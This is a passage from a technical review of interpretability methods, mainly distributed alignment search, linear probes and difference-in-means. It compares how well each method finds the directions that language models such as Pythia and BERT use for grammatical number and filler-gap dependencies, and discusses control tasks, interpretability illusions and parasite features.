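2. Replace "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", and train a new direction at every site. Swapping Jane's value into John's sentence should now make "give" more likely relative to "dog".
3. At each site, subtract the second log odds-ratio from the first.
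4. Take the largest difference in each layer and average over the layers.

If the swap scores 4.5 on the pronouns at some site and 1.5 on the arbitrary words, selectivity there is the difference, 3.0. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS has an overall effect of 4.18 on this task and a selectivity of 3.15, so most of its effect remains after the subtraction.

On many other tasks, very little does. These are the average selectivity scores over all 29 tasks:

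| Model | DAS | Logistic probe | Difference-in-means | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| 70M | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 | 2.77 |
| 410M | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 | 4.45 |
| 1B | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 | 4.29 |
| 2.8B | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 | 4.67 |
| 6.9B | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 4.36 |

DAS leads only in the three smallest models. The probe outperforms it in models with 160M parameters or more, and difference-in-means also outperforms it in the three largest. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

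The averages again hide large differences between tasks. Here are six of them in Pythia-6.9B:

| Task | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Full swap selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard/guards that the customers hated → is/are | 5.82 | 4.40 | 8.22 | 7.42 |
| No/The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has → ever/never | 14.01 | 0.73 | 6.36 | 6.31 |
| The fact that the brother said that/who the friend trusted → the/was | 9.95 | 0.43 | 2.04 | 2.47 |
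| I know that/what the uncle grabbed → him/full stop | 11.15 | 1.27 | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| What the young man did/ate was → make/for | 14.71 | 2.17 | 10.39 | 12.71 |
| While the students dressed, / dressed the comedian who told bad jokes → was/for | 17.55 | 5.03 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

DAS falls from 14.01 to 0.73 on "ever", so its control effect at the sites where it works best must average at least 13.28. This means DAS can multiply the odds of "dog" over "give", or the reverse, by more than half a million, using sentences about consultants and taxi drivers.

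DAS keeps about 70% of its effect (3.3 of 4.8) on the seven number and gender tasks and about 19% (2.2 of 11.6) on the other 22. Its raw effect had matched the full swap on the first group and far exceeded it on the second, so the control supports the suspicion that the excess comes largely from the search. However, DAS is more selective than the probe on ten tasks, including five of the six garden paths and all four tasks on main and subordinate clauses. On the garden path in the table, DAS can move the arbitrary words a long way, but it moves "was" and "for" considerably further.

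### What the selectivity score measures

The probe's selectivity in Pythia-6.9B (3.79) is higher than its original effect (3.42). This happens on 15 of the 29 tasks, which is only possible if the control effect is negative at some sites. In the cleft task, the full swap has an effect of 5.81 and a selectivity of 12.71, so replacing the activation at some site in a typical layer must favour the wrong arbitrary word by a factor of about 1,000.

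The likely reason is that "give" is not a neutral word. "What the young man did was" can continue with "give" as well as with "make", but "What the young man ate was" cannot. If the control task pairs "give" with the "ate" sentences, any swap that carries the real feature will push "give" in the wrong direction for the control task. The same problem arises with agreement, because "give" can follow "the guards" but not "the guard". The probe's selectivity then rises because its swap moves "give" as English grammar requires. This explanation is an inference from the scores, but it fits the two kinds of task where selectivity exceeds the effect by most.

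More basically, only DAS trains again for the control task's new words. A probe learns from the classes, which the control task doesn't change, so it returns the same direction as before. Difference-in-means does too, and a full swap has no direction to learn. For these methods, the control only measures how one fixed intervention affects two other words. Exchanging "dog" and "give" would reverse the sign of that effect, so its average over both assignments would be exactly zero at every site, and the probe's selectivity would equal its original 3.42. DAS can find a positive effect under either assignment.

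This can penalise DAS even when it has found the right direction. In the earlier first-order approximation, a swap along $a$ has the effect $(g \cdot a)(a \cdot \delta)$. Suppose $\delta = (2, 0)$, the gradient for "is" and "are" is $g = (3, 0)$, and the gradient for "dog" and "give" is $g' = (0, 3)$.

| | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | $a = (1, 0)$, effect 6 | $a = (1, 0)$, effect 0 | 6 |
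| DAS | $a = (1, 0)$, effect 6 | $a = (0.71, 0.71)$, effect 3 | 3 |

Both methods return the same direction for subject number, and the model uses it, but DAS gets half the selectivity. More generally, if the later layers are equally sensitive to both pairs of words, DAS's expected selectivity, averaged over the two assignments, is $g \cdot \delta/2$, or half the effect of a full swap. The measured averages in Pythia-6.9B are 2.48 and 4.20, a ratio of 0.59. Real swaps are too large for the approximation to be reliable, so the rough match may be a coincidence. A low selectivity for DAS is evidence that the search can produce effects without a mechanism behind them, but it doesn't show that the direction DAS found for "is" and "are" is wrong.

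CausalGym's control is also narrower than Hewitt and Liang's. Hewitt and Liang's control gives each word a random label, which removes the linguistic category from the task. In CausalGym's control, the arbitrary outputs "dog" and "give" still correspond to singular and plural, so DAS may succeed by using the model's real number feature and mapping it to a new output. The control tests how freely DAS can choose the output, but not whether it could also construct a feature on the input side.

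*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, to measure what the probe decodes beyond position. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can tell successes from failures there. All 50 probes at the main layers passed the second test, with average selectivities of 0.28 and 0.26 in the two models.

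### Effects in untrained networks

Another check is to run the search on an untrained network. *Interpretability at Scale* reported a substantial effect for a variant of DAS on such a network, and the untrained Pythia-1B also showed some effect.

With random weights, different words still produce different activations, and changing an activation still changes the output. By the first-order formula, DAS needs only these two properties, even if $g$ and $\delta$ are perpendicular. Training can make $g$ or $\delta$ larger without connecting them, so an untrained network gives only a rough estimate of what DAS could achieve by search alone in a trained one.

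### Interpretability illusions

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe how a swap could change the output through a route the model does not normally use. The geometry matches the earlier example, where a full swap did nothing but a diagonal swap had an effect of 4. One direction distinguishes the inputs but does not influence the output. A second, "dormant" direction could influence the output but has the same value on both inputs, so neither direction carries the feature through the model. They report such a case in GPT-2, in the feed-forward part of a layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They consider the problem less likely in the residual stream, where CausalGym intervenes, and they found a direction there that passed further mechanistic tests.

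Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether the effect survives. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the signal, but removing the ignored part of its direction leaves only 20% of the effect. Wu and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect real representations to avoid directions that the next layer ignores. They also point out that the swaps in GPT-2's feed-forward layers produced the right answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The reply shows that the test is unreliable, but DAS can still combine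 unrelated directions, and the "dog" and "give" results suggest that it often does.

### What unrestricted maps can fit

The search described so far optimizes only one direction, but the definition of causal abstraction allows far more freedom. An experimenter may transform the activation with any invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, then swap some of the transformed coordinates and transform back. DAS restricts $\phi$ to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, one can align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves it.

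The proof needs a few assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs, which is true of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from it and compute whatever the algorithm requires. If every output is reachable, the map can then select an activation that produces the answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and produce outputs that depend on its activations.

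Sutter and colleagues tested this by replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network. They first used the task from the original DAS work, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the equality variables are no longer linearly available. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps, but the most complex of these also reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random weights.

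The second task was indirect object identification, which is also in MIB. The hypothesised algorithm stores which of two orders the names occur in. Non-linear maps aligned it almost perfectly with randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31M to 410M parameters. The 410M model starts to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map reached near-perfect accuracy at every step, including step 0. Rotations followed the model's task performance much more closely and approached perfect alignment only in the fully trained model.

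The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. The maps they trained worked on unseen test sentences but failed when those sentences used names absent from training, so testing on new vocabulary is a stricter check than testing on new combinations of familiar words. They also could not fit every hypothesis in practice. In the comparison task, a hypothesis that the network stores the first object stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was too small.

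The success of rotations tracks the model's competence, which suggests that they are the right choice. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. A search that only looks for linear features can't establish that the model's features are linear. The dilemma in their paper's title is that DAS might miss subject number if it had a non-linear form, but a map flexible enough to find it might also find things that aren't there.

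The restriction to linear maps may still be reasonable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly, though some linear features need more than one dimension. But most searches for causal variables have used linear maps, which weakens this evidence.

### Spurious features with linear maps

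Linearity doesn't rule out spurious features either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tested this with a rule that English does not have:

- The man next to the counter → is
- The woman next to the counter → are

A competent model represents the subject's gender and has directions that control the verb's number, but it should not use gender to choose between "is" and "are". If an intervention on gender appears to control the verb, the alignment map must have created the connection. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

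They used a map slightly more flexible than the one in DAS. It rotates the activation and then applies an arbitrary invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, after which they swap only the first. This changes the intervention to

$$h_b \;\rightarrow\; h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

where $r$ reads the difference between the sentences and $w$ is the direction in which the activation moves. In ordinary DAS, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector. If gender and verb number lie along perpendicular directions, a rotation can convert at most half of the difference in gender into movement along the number direction. With separate vectors, the map can amplify that movement as much as it likes.

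In Pythia-1B, the more flexible map made gender control the verb strongly across layers. Rotations also had a noticeable but less consistent effect. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can always build such a feature if one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

This parasite is harmless because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with gender. Their second example is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and we might expect it to store whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the more flexible map found two dimensions that appeared to control it. When Sutter and colleagues deleted those dimensions, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after deleting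 random ones. Models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, but this is still good evidence that Llama doesn't need the supposed carry variable to add.

Parasite features are a broader category than Makelov and colleagues' illusions, because the direction that distinguishes the inputs may have a real function elsewhere in the model, as gender does when the model predicts a pronoun. The feature is spurious because the model itself does not connect the two directions, regardless of whether a layer ignores one of them. In the gender example, knowledge of English is enough to establish this, but a less familiar hypothesis requires examining the model.

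Sutter and colleagues propose looking at the plane that the map has learned. They moved activations to points across it and recorded how the output changed. For the gender rule, masculine and feminine subjects separated along one diagonal, while the regions that favoured singular and plural verbs separated along the other. Moving an activation from the masculine cluster to the feminine one therefore did not take it from one output region to the other. They repeated the procedure for real subject–verb agreement in the same model, at the layer where the swap worked best (log odds-ratio 4.3). There, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, respectively.

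## Subject–verb agreement

Sutter and colleagues' result for real agreement fits CausalGym's agreement scores, where the probe came close to DAS. Both results suggest that the direction that best predicts number lies close to the one that best controls the verb. If so, a classifier trained without the model's output should still yield a direction that changes the verb. Researchers tested this on agreement five years before DAS was introduced.

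### Correcting an LSTM

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. An LSTM is a network that reads one word at a time and carries its memory forward in a hidden state and a memory cell. They recorded the network's internal states on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and trained classifiers to predict from those states whether the main verb was singular or plural. Classifiers using the second layer's memory cell were right 91% of the time, averaged over positions, on sentences where the LSTM preferred the correct verb, but only 65% of the time where it preferred the wrong one. The difference began at the subject, before any distractor had appeared.

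They therefore intervened just after the subject. They compared the classifier's prediction with the correct label and adjusted the LSTM's state to reduce the error. For a logistic classifier with weights $w$, prediction $q(h)$ and correct label $y$, the adjustment is

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \eta\,(q(h) - y)\,w$$

which is a step along the probe's own direction, and a longer one the more wrong the probe is. With $\eta = 0.5$, accuracy on a test of long-distance agreement rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. On nonsense sentences with the same grammar, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", the unaltered LSTM slightly preferred "suggest", by 0.06 in log-probability. After the intervention, it preferred "suggests" by 0.75.

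The LSTM clearly responds to changes along the probe's direction, but it is unclear how much of its number information lies along that direction, because the intervention used the correct answer and removed only about a third of the errors on ordinary sentences. The direction also depends on the position in the sentence. Classifiers trained at the subject did poorly on later words, while those trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked well on one another's positions. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM represents number in at least two ways, one around the subject and another for carrying it to the verb.

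### Deleting and reversing number in BERT

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues investigated where BERT uses grammatical number. They masked the verb in Wikipedia sentences and had BERT choose between its singular and plural forms. They then removed information about number using the method of Elazar and colleagues. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

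| Layer | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number deleted at the subject | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number deleted at the masked verb | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Above layer 0, deleting as many random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point. At layer 8, deleting number information at either position has almost no effect, so by then most of it must be elsewhere in the sentence. Attention-blocking results from Lasri and colleagues support this. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the masked verb from attending to the subject, but by up to 40 when they stopped every token from attending to it. Most of the information evidently travels through intermediate words, as Arora and colleagues later found in Pythia.

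Results from BERT also show that a probe can predict number perfectly and still miss what the model uses at a given position, if the probe was trained on other kinds of token. A classifier trained on nouns and visible verbs together predicted the number of masked verbs perfectly. Deleting its directions at the subject hurt BERT's choice of verb, but deleting them at the masked verb had little effect. Verb choice did suffer when the directions deleted there were learned from masked verbs. In the later layers, the probe directions for nouns and verbs were mostly perpendicular.

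Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed number instead of deleting it. They found up to eight perpendicular probe directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ from activations at the subject and applied

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h - \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{k}(b_j \cdot h)\,b_j$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ deletes the values along these directions, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses their sign. The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". With $k = 8$ and $\alpha = 5$, reversing number at every position in layer 8 reduced BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%. Reversing it at the subject alone reduced accuracy to 57.5%.

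The average for the subject alone combines two cases. In "The author that the teachers admire", only "author" shows the subject's number, and reversing number there in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers", the verb "admires" also shows it, and reversing number at the subject had no effect. Reversing it at both "author" and "admires" also had no effect, so BERT had spread the information further. In layers 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject had no effect at any position. When Hao and Linzen learned new directions at the main verb, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%.

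The directions were also quite specific to number. Intervening on them in words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, but the same intervention on a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 52.8 on average.

However, $\alpha = 5$ turns a value of 1 into −4, which is on the other side of zero and four times as far away. Hao and Linzen chose this setting because it had the largest effect, though weaker settings gave the same pattern. The experiment shows that probe directions can control the verb, but an ordinary plural subject might not affect BERT as strongly. An interchange intervention avoids this uncertainty by taking its value from a real sentence.

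### Complete and selective interventions

An intervention on grammatical number can fail by leaving the old value readable or by changing other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) measures both failures with validation probes, which are classifiers not used in the intervention.

Completeness measures how close a validation probe's prediction comes to the intended one. If an intervention is meant to turn singular into plural and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the intervention is meant to delete number, the target is 50–50, and completeness for two classes is $1 - 2d$, where $d$ is the distance from 0.5, so a prediction of 0.8 for plural scores 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes another validation probe's prediction of a different property, in this case the number of a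 distractor before the verb. This is a different measure from the control-task selectivity in the previous section. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low.

They compared six interventions on BERT's activation at the masked verb. AlterRep pushes the activation to the other side of a series of linear classifiers. FGSM, AutoAttack and PGD make small changes to the activation that lead a non-linear probe to predict the other number. INLP is the deletion method that Lasri and colleagues used, and RLACE deletes a subspace chosen to leave a linear classifier as little as possible to work with. These are the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

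| Intervention | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Reverses, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Reverses, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Deletes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

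Stronger interventions were generally more complete but less selective, and the deletion methods were not very complete at any strength. AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the direction can't explain the difference between them. Canby and colleagues suggest that the cause is deletion itself, because every English subject has number and an activation without it corresponds to no possible input. At most strengths, AlterRep also reduced BERT's agreement accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero, so for number at the final layer, a set of probe directions is enough to control the verb almost completely.

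In layers 1 to 9, the non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep, and Canby and colleagues raise the possibility that BERT represents number less linearly there. But Lasri and colleagues' deletion results show that before layer 9, BERT's choice barely depends on the number information at the masked verb. The early-layer scores may therefore describe information that is readable at that position but that BERT is not yet using. Canby and colleagues measured the effect on the verb itself only in the final layer. They did not include DAS, which, unlike their methods, needs minimal pairs.

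### An agreement axis in six models

The strongest recent evidence comes from a method that uses the model's output but does not train on interventions. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) looks for the smallest subspace that controls agreement in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. It uses half of its 1,200 prompts to find the subspace and the other half to test it. Each prompt pairs a subject with a distractor of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets".

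The procedure, called algorithmic core extraction, has four steps:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt, subtract the average, and stack the results as rows of a matrix $H$.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the verb preference, which is the scores of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was", and stack the gradients as rows of $J$.
3. Find the leading left singular vector $u$ of $HJ^\top$. It gives each prompt a weight according to how its activation varies along directions that affect the verb.
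4. Take $H^\top u$, scaled to length one, as the axis.

If the gradient were the same vector $g$ for every prompt, the axis would be proportional to $\Sigma_h g$, where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the activations. This is Haufe and colleagues' conversion from filter to pattern, applied to the model's gradient instead of a trained probe's weights. In the earlier two-dimensional example, it gives (0.88, 0.47), almost the same as the strongest swap, (0.89, 0.45). How close the two are depends on the numbers chosen for the example.

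The method can return several dimensions, but for agreement it found essentially one. In five of the models, the second direction's squared singular value was between 1/40 and 1/531 of the first's. In GPT-2 Large, Schiffman chose a layer from which the map to the output is linear, which forces a single direction. One layer earlier, the ratio was still about 1/2,500.

Schiffman tested each axis by keeping only the activation's variation along it, removing that variation, and reflecting it about the average. The reflection does not overshoot, unlike the setting $\alpha = 5$ in BERT. Each score is an AUC, the probability that a random plural prompt produces a stronger preference for plural verbs than a random singular prompt does. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal.

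| Model | Layer | Unaltered | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

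These scores compare prompts with one another, so they do not measure how often the preferred verb flips. For one prompt, "The key next to the cabinets", flipping the axis lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

Removing the axis leaves scores well below 0.5, the chance level expected of a model with no information about number. This is probably because the distractor always has the opposite number from the subject, so once the subject's number is gone, whatever the model retains about "cabinets" favors the wrong verb form. The same effect could explain why keeping only the axis improves on the unaltered model.

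All six axes come from late layers, so they could encode an already selected verb form instead of the subject's number. Schiffman flipped the axis during generation wherever one of the four verbs that defined the axis was a likely next word, and errors also appeared with other verbs, such as "artificial intelligence have". The axis therefore covers more than those four verbs, but it could still be a general feature for plural verbs.

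The axis had an average cosine of 0.92 with difference-in-means, an angle of about 23°. Schiffman also shows that the two would coincide if the gradient were the weight vector of a least-squares probe. The high cosine is therefore partly a result of how the axis is defined. When the class averages are far apart, their difference, $\delta$, dominates the covariance $\Sigma_h$ and pulls $\Sigma_h g$ towards $\delta$ for almost any gradient $g$. Still, a method that uses the model's output finds a direction close to the one found using only labels, and the axis works as an intervention. Schiffman did not compare it with a trained probe or with DAS.

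### Different kinds of agreement

English also has agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") and between pronouns and their antecedents ("himself", "themselves"). If a model had one number feature for all of these, the same parts of the model should respond to each. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 phenomena. For each phenomenon, they picked the 1% of residual stream entries whose size differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

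The selected units were stable, with 63–95% of them recurring when the selection was repeated on the other half of the sentences. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on the phenomenon by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, so the evidence that models use these units is much stronger for some models than for others.

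Each of the three types of agreement shared an average of 15–23% of its selected units with the other two, compared with 6–8% for phenomena that don't involve agreement. Within subject–verb agreement, different constructions shared 40% of their selected units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the same pattern in Russian and Chinese. They also found that, across 57 languages, those with more similar grammars shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

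This suggests partial sharing, but what is shared may not be a number direction. The selection contrasts correct sentences with incorrect ones, not singular with plural, so the shared units may respond to agreement violations regardless of the subject's number. It also examines single entries of the residual stream, so it could miss a feature spread thinly over many entries. A more direct test would learn a number direction on verbs and swap it in sentences with reflexives.

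### When number becomes readable and when it matters

A probe and the model's behaviour can also come apart over the course of training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, add a third measurement, the sensitivity of the training loss to the probe's direction. For a probe direction $a$ and gradients $g$ of the next-token loss on ordinary text, the share of the gradient along $a$ is

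$$\pi = \frac{\sum (a \cdot g)^2}{\sum \|g\|^2}$$

For a binary feature such as number, Concept Energy is $\log_2(\pi_{\text{real}}/\pi_{\text{control}})$, where $\pi$ is the fraction of the squared gradient that a direction captures, and the control direction comes from a probe trained on arbitrary labels. If the number direction captures 1/128 of the squared gradient and the control direction captures 1/512, Concept Energy is 2.

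In Pythia-410M, the agreement probe improved fastest around step 297, and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357. The model was not saved often enough to tell which came first. Accuracy on BLiMP's agreement sentences rose fastest much later, around step 1,414. For most of the 12 other features that Wang and colleagues studied, such as word class and named entities, Concept Energy peaked before the probe's fastest improvement.

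The probe's early rise may partly reflect a shortcut. Because the test sentences contain distractors of the opposite number, a classifier that uses only the last word before the verb is 84.7% accurate. Wang and colleagues also caution that Concept Energy shows that the loss is sensitive to the probe's direction, not that a model relies on the feature. That sensitivity might involve many predictions other than the verb.

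The delay before behaviour changes fits other work on the same family of models. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed ten training runs of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B. At step 512, every run preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, and each got both sentences right in fewer than 2% of minimal pairs. By step 2,000, the median for the ten Pythia-410M runs was 96.9% of pairs. Number therefore seems to be readable several hundred steps before it determines the verb.

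In Pythia-1B, two attention heads controlled agreement early in training, but a different head controlled it by the end, while accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 94.8%. In the final model, 18 neurons and that head captured the main route from subject to verb, and the information passed through the head along one dimension. A direction found in one version of a model may therefore not have the same role in a later one, even if agreement accuracy stays high.

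### Why number may be a favourable case

The predictive and causal directions for number could align because number needs only one dimension, English marks it on many nouns, and it affects only a few verb forms. Researchers have tested some of these possible reasons much more than others.

The claim that a single dimension controls agreement has the best support. One axis controls agreement in the late layers of Schiffman's six models, one dimension carries it through the head in Pythia-1B, and swapping one dimension works as well as a full swap in CausalGym. This holds for particular positions and layers, since BERT's directions for nouns and verbs differ. Most of the evidence also comes from templates. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) points out that models do unevenly on complex agreement, which may mean they rely on narrower patterns instead of one general rule.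 However, Yao and colleagues found that their small circuit also worked on relative clauses and on natural sentences from Wikipedia.

Having a single effective direction does not fully explain this, though, because DAS also finds one for commas and negative words, and there it far outscores the probe.

The variety of nouns might explain that difference, because it keeps DAS from exploiting any one pair of words. The evidence so far is the pattern across CausalGym's tasks, which also differ in many other ways. One could test this explanation by training DAS on agreement with a single noun, such as "author" and "authors", and then with hundreds. If variety matters, DAS should have a far larger effect than the full swap when trained on one noun, and an effect closer to the full swap's when trained on hundreds. Testing the direction learned from many nouns on invented ones, which *(V)LMs generalize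 beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) uses to test agreement, would show whether it extends to words the model has never seen.

The small number of verb forms probably matters least, because DAS and the probe are far apart on CausalGym's comma tasks, which have only two target words. Having few forms does give the later layers a consistent way of using grammatical number, and the spread of errors to other verbs in Schiffman's generated text suggests that those forms share a direction.

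## Filler–gap dependencies

A filler–gap dependency connects a word to a position where no word appears, whereas subject–verb agreement connects two words that are both in the sentence. On CausalGym's filler–gap tasks, DAS directions had nearly three times the effect of probe directions, so whether DAS has found something the model itself uses matters more here than for agreement. Since 2025, researchers have investigated this question by training a direction on one set of sentences and testing it on sentences with a different construction, vocabulary or language.

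### One dependency in seven constructions

Take this minimal pair:

- I know that the man liked → him
- I know who the man liked → full stop

The verb "liked" needs an object. In "I know that the man liked", the object still has to follow the verb. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object, so the usual object position is empty and the sentence can end. "Who" is the filler and the empty position is the gap. To predict the full stop after "liked", a model has to retain the information that a filler appeared earlier. Many words can come between "who" and "liked", as in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked".

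Boguraev and colleagues built minimal pairs for seven English constructions with this dependency:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question, "know" | I know who the man liked → full stop | I know that the man liked → him |
| Embedded question, "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked → full stop | I wonder if the man liked → him |
| Main-clause (matrix) question | Who did the man like → question mark | Did the man like → him |
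| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked → was | The boy and the man liked → him |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked → full stop | It was clear that the man liked → the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked → was | That the man liked → it |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked → full stop | Actually, the man liked → the boy |

In most linguistic theories, these seven constructions share much of their structure, though each has its own peculiarities. A language model could in principle learn a separate mechanism for each one. If it has instead learned one general mechanism, a direction that DAS finds in embedded questions should also work in clefts.

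### Why transfer is a harder test

DAS can score well on the kind of sentence it was trained on without finding anything the model uses, because it can make the first-order effect $(g \cdot a)(a \cdot \delta)$ positive even if $\delta$ and $g$ are unrelated.

Suppose activations have three coordinates. "Who" and "that" differ only in the first, so their difference is $\delta = (2, 0, 0)$, and the later layers respond only to the third, so $g = (0, 0, 4)$. DAS finds $a = (0.71, 0, 0.71)$, which has an effect of 4. The swap still works on new sentences of the same kind, because they contain "who" and "that" again, so testing on them won't expose the problem. But in a cleft the alternating words are "the boy" and "clear", which might differ in the second coordinate instead, giving $\delta' = (0, 2, 0)$. Then $a \cdot \delta' = 0$ and the swap does nothing. A direction for a filler feature that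 both constructions share and the later layers use would still have an effect in the cleft.

Successful transfer between two constructions is therefore more informative the more their words differ. Five of the seven constructions have "who" as the filler, and in four of them the sentence with the filler continues with a full stop. A direction that detected "who" and made a full stop more likely could transfer between the two kinds of embedded question without encoding any syntax. Transfer from an embedded question to a pseudo-cleft or a cleft is more informative, because the next word in the pseudo-cleft is "was" and the cleft has no "who".

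### Transfer between constructions

Boguraev and colleagues trained one-dimensional DAS in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at the filler, the article, the noun and the verb in every layer. They trained each direction either on a single construction or on six constructions, with the seventh held out. Each training set had 200 sentences plus their partners. They varied whether the filler was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), and whether one clause or two came between filler and gap. A direction's score at a position is its average log odds-ratio in the best layer.

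They also tested every direction on two kinds of sentence where it should fail. One was agreement ("The boy/boys that the man liked" → "is/are"), where the two versions differ only in number. The other had the same output words as a filler–gap pair but no filler. For example, "Once some man ran" should end with a full stop, while "Today that boy liked" needs "him". This second test guards against directions that merely promote full stops, but only at the verb, because the earlier words don't affect the continuation and a swap there has nothing to transfer, whichever direction is used.

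In the one-clause sentences, transfer to held-out constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position. With two clauses, this was true at nearly every position. The size of the effects is easiest to see from a regression that Boguraev and colleagues fitted to the results of the leave-one-out experiment. Adding up its coefficients for Pythia-1.4B gives these log odds-ratios:

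| Tested on | At the filler | At "the" | At the noun | At the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar construction, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Familiar construction, other animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
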